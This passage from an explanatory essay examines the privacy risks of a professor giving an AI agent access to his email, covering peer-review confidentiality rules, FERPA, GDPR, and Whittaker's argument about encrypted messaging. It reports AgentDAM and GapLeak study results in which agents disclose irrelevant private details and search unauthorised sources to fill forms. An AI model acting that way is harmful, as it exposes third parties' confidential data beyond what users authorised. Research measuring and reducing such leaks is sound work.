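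The National Radio Astronomy Observatory's *Conflicts and Confidentiality in the Review Process* forbids reviewers of proposals for time on its radio telescopes to upload the proposals to AI services or use AI to judge their strengths and weaknesses. It allows them to use AI to make their own text more readable, but this is hard to do safely with an agent, because a reviewer's critique may reveal details of the proposal and the agent may open the proposal itself to understand the critique. For the Roman Space Telescope, IPAC's *Proposal Templates* likewise forbids reviewers to upload proposals or review materials.

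NASA's guidance is mainly for people who write proposals. Its *FAQs* warn them that AI companies often store prompts, and that other users of the same system, including competitors, may later benefit from what a prompt contained. Some material, such as designs for spacecraft parts, is also subject to export controls, and NASA forbids proposers to upload controlled proposal material to a website that non-US persons can reach. An astrophysicist who helps build a satellite instrument may have such designs in his email.

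NASA also hides proposers' names from reviewers in most of its science programmes. An agent with access to a reviewer's mailbox could identify an anonymous proposer by finding an email in which a colleague described the same project. The reviewer might recognise the project from memory, but the agent can search 20 years of mail.

Journals have similar rules. *Nature* asks referees not to upload manuscripts to generative AI tools, according to SUNY's *Using AI to Evaluate Research and Scholarship*. The University of Rochester's *Notice to research community* (2023) recommends that its researchers follow the NIH and NSF restriction for every other funder too, unless they have explicit written permission. The University of North Carolina's *Peer Review* tells its researchers never to share information they gain by reviewing grants or publications. Neither policy specifically addresses agents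 with access to an account, but a senior scientist who followed them strictly would have to keep an agent out of most of their reviewing mail. Kipping's account does not mention whether the Institute has its own rule.

### Students' records and European data-protection law

In the United States, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA) protects students' records at institutions that receive money from the Department of Education. These institutions generally need a student's written consent before they disclose identifiable information from those records. An email from a dean about a student's failed exam can be such a record, even in a professor's inbox.

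FERPA's exception for contractors lets a university have an outside company handle records if the company does work the university's own staff would otherwise do and the university directly controls how the company uses and maintains the records. A university that buys an AI service under a suitable contract may meet these conditions. A professor who pays for an agent himself and accepts consumer terms gives the university no such control, so the exception would be hard to invoke.

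FERPA also exempts the private notes a teacher keeps as a memory aid, as long as only the teacher and a temporary substitute can access them. Congress had no reason to consider whether notes still qualify once an AI provider has received them. Students can do little to enforce these rules. The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that they cannot sue under FERPA, and the government's main sanction, cutting off federal funds, applies to the institution.

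Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers much more. It applies to almost any information about an identifiable living person, including a name in an email. It exempts purely personal or household activities, but a professor's work mail doesn't qualify. The organisation that decides why and how to use the data, normally the university, needs a legal basis for using it and a contract with any company that processes the data on its behalf. Using health information requires stronger justification, and sending data outside Europe requires further safeguards.

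If a professor in Munich connected his work email to an agent through a personal account, a company that has no contract with his university could end up processing its students' data. GDPR doesn't generally apply to an American professor just because he writes to colleagues in Germany, though it does bind their universities when they send him personal data. A German student's email can therefore lose some legal protection when it is sent to Princeton, whether or not an agent reads it there.

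### Graduate applicants

According to *The Forbidden Fruit Has Already Been Bitten*, the professor used AI to help screen graduate applicants, but the AI did not make the decisions. He considered the outcome the best of his career. This account is second-hand, and it is unclear who the applicants were, because the Institute grants no degrees and admits no doctoral students. He may have been helping a university choose its students, or the writer may have confused graduate applicants with young researchers applying for the Institute's temporary positions.

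FERPA protects people who have attended an institution, so it wouldn't cover rejected applicants or candidates for research jobs. GDPR gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing. A professor who reads each file and uses the model as a second opinion probably complies. If the model ranks 300 files and he reads only the top 30, it has in effect rejected the other 270 by itself.

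His satisfaction with the outcome is weak evidence that the choices were good. He could tell at once that the screening was faster, but it takes years to see how students turn out, and he will never see how the rejected ones would have done. The applications also contain letters that other scientists wrote for a committee. Those scientists and the applicants may not have known that a model would read the applications.

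### Whittaker's argument about encrypted messages

Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, argues that agents can take away the privacy of everyone in a conversation, including people who don't use them. Signal encrypts messages end to end, so only the devices of the people in the conversation can decrypt them. But the recipient's device has to display them as ordinary text. If an agent on that device can read the screen or open the messaging app, it can get the text without breaking any encryption.

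*Delegated decisions, amplified risks* (Digital Watch, 2025) is the transcript of an interview at a UN conference in Geneva. In it, Whittaker describes an agent that needs the user's calendar, credit card, browser, contacts and messages to book a restaurant for a group of friends. Operating systems usually limit what one app can access in another, and she says an agent with such access breaks the "blood-brain barrier" between the operating system and the apps. She compares this to root access but says she is using the term loosely.

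Her argument gets stronger as a conversation gets larger. If each of ten people in a group chat independently has a 5 per cent chance of running such an agent, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, and the others have no way of knowing.

One reply is to process the data on the user's own device. Microsoft's Recall, a feature for certain Windows computers, takes a screenshot every few seconds and turns the text in it into a searchable database. All of this happens on the computer, and since the security community objected to the original design, users have had to switch the feature on and sign in with Windows Hello. Learning Library's *Velvet Glove Coup* is the transcript of a talk that Udbhav Tiwari, a vice-president of Signal, gave with Whittaker at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference. Tiwari says that despite these protections,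 malware can still easily extract the database once the user has logged in. Local processing keeps messages away from a provider but creates an archive that an intruder could steal. It also doesn't help with the agents the professor used, because their models run in the cloud.

Another reply is to leave some apps out. Kenneth Cukier, the *Economist* journalist who interviewed Whittaker, suggested that people could keep using Signal by hand and let agents work everywhere else. Signal has done something like this on Windows, where it uses the same protection that stops people recording films on Netflix to keep Recall from capturing its window. But the protection also hinders blind users' screen readers, and prevents people from sharing the window in a video call unless they turn it off. A Windows update could make it ineffective. Whittaker wants operating systems to keep agents out of every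 app unless its developer has explicitly agreed to let them in.

Even when an agent can read someone's messages, encryption still stops Signal, the phone company and anyone listening on the network from reading them. Encryption never protected people from the person at the other end, who could always take a screenshot or forward a message. But an agent may read every conversation to make a dinner reservation, whereas a person who forwards a message has chosen to share that one.

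The argument applies only partly to the professor. Ordinary email is not end-to-end encrypted, so his email provider could already read it. If his agent could reach only his mail account, it could not read his Signal messages. If it could also see his laptop's screen, it could read any Signal messages he opened there, and colleagues who had moved a sensitive discussion from email to Signal would lose much of the privacy they had gained.

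### How often agents share what a task doesn't need

An agent with a good reason to read private information may still put it in the wrong place. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 246 tasks on working copies of a shopping site, a discussion forum and GitLab, a site where programmers work together. Each task came with an invented chat or email thread that contained both the information the agent needed and a sensitive detail it did not need. In one task, the agent had to approve a colleague's code with a short comment. The conversation mentioned that someone named Rachel would soon be away, and the agent included this in the comment.

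Although nobody was attacking the agents or trying to trick them, they disclosed the irrelevant detail in 12 to 46 per cent of cases with the standard set-up, depending on the model. The models included versions of GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now very old, so these rates are a poor guide to current ones. A more lasting result is that the models handled privacy better when researchers asked them whether sharing something was appropriate than when they acted as agents. A professor therefore can't test how his agent behaves just by asking it about confidentiality.

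The researchers also tried to reduce the leaks. Having another model remove sensitive details beforehand was ineffective, but detailed privacy instructions that made the agent reason about what to share cut leaks significantly with little loss of performance. But Chaudhuri (2025), one of the researchers, said in a short talk that December, *Privacy and Security Challenges in AI Agents*, that such prompting "did not help very much". The published results are better evidence than a brief remark in a talk, but the disagreement is a reason not to rely on instructions alone.

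A newer study, *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), examines what happens when an agent lacks information it needs. It distinguishes the sources a user has authorised for a task, *L*, from more sensitive sources, *H*, which the agent can reach but the user has not authorised. The problem arises when a website asks for a piece of information, *g*, that is in *H* but not in *L*. A person would often leave the field blank, but an agent tends to search for the information and read other private material along the way. That material is then in its context window when the form prompts it to add more.

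A professor might ask his agent to register a visiting speaker for a conference, using the speaker's short biography. If the form requires a date of birth, the agent may search the mailbox and take it from an old visa application. The agent could then enter details of the speaker's health or family in an optional box for "anything that would help us plan the visit".

The researchers tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on job applications, product returns, travel bookings and medical forms. The average rate of unauthorised disclosure was about 37 per cent. Some of the information belonged to third parties such as job referees, fellow travellers and relatives. The websites used only ordinary-looking fields and helpful-sounding advice, with no hidden instructions, so a filter for prompt injection would have detected little.

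The simulated sites were designed to draw out as much information as possible, so the figure is not the rate to expect on an honest website. Cheong and colleagues also counted anything entered in an optional field as unauthorised, even if some users would not have minded. Newer models than those tested were already available when the study appeared in November. The figure can't be compared directly with the results of *AgentDAM*, which had no hostile websites.

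The results for the defences matter more to someone in the professor's position. When the researchers told agents to use only authorised sources, the agents still disclosed unauthorised content in 77 per cent of the tasks they completed, and their completion rate fell to 30 per cent. A separate check that inspected each field just before submission and removed unauthorised content eliminated over 96 per cent of the disclosures without making the agents less successful. That check depends on identifying which information the task requires. Unlike a medical form, a reply to a colleague has no fixed set of required fields, and only the professor may know that a harmless-looking sentence in it came from a confidential letter.
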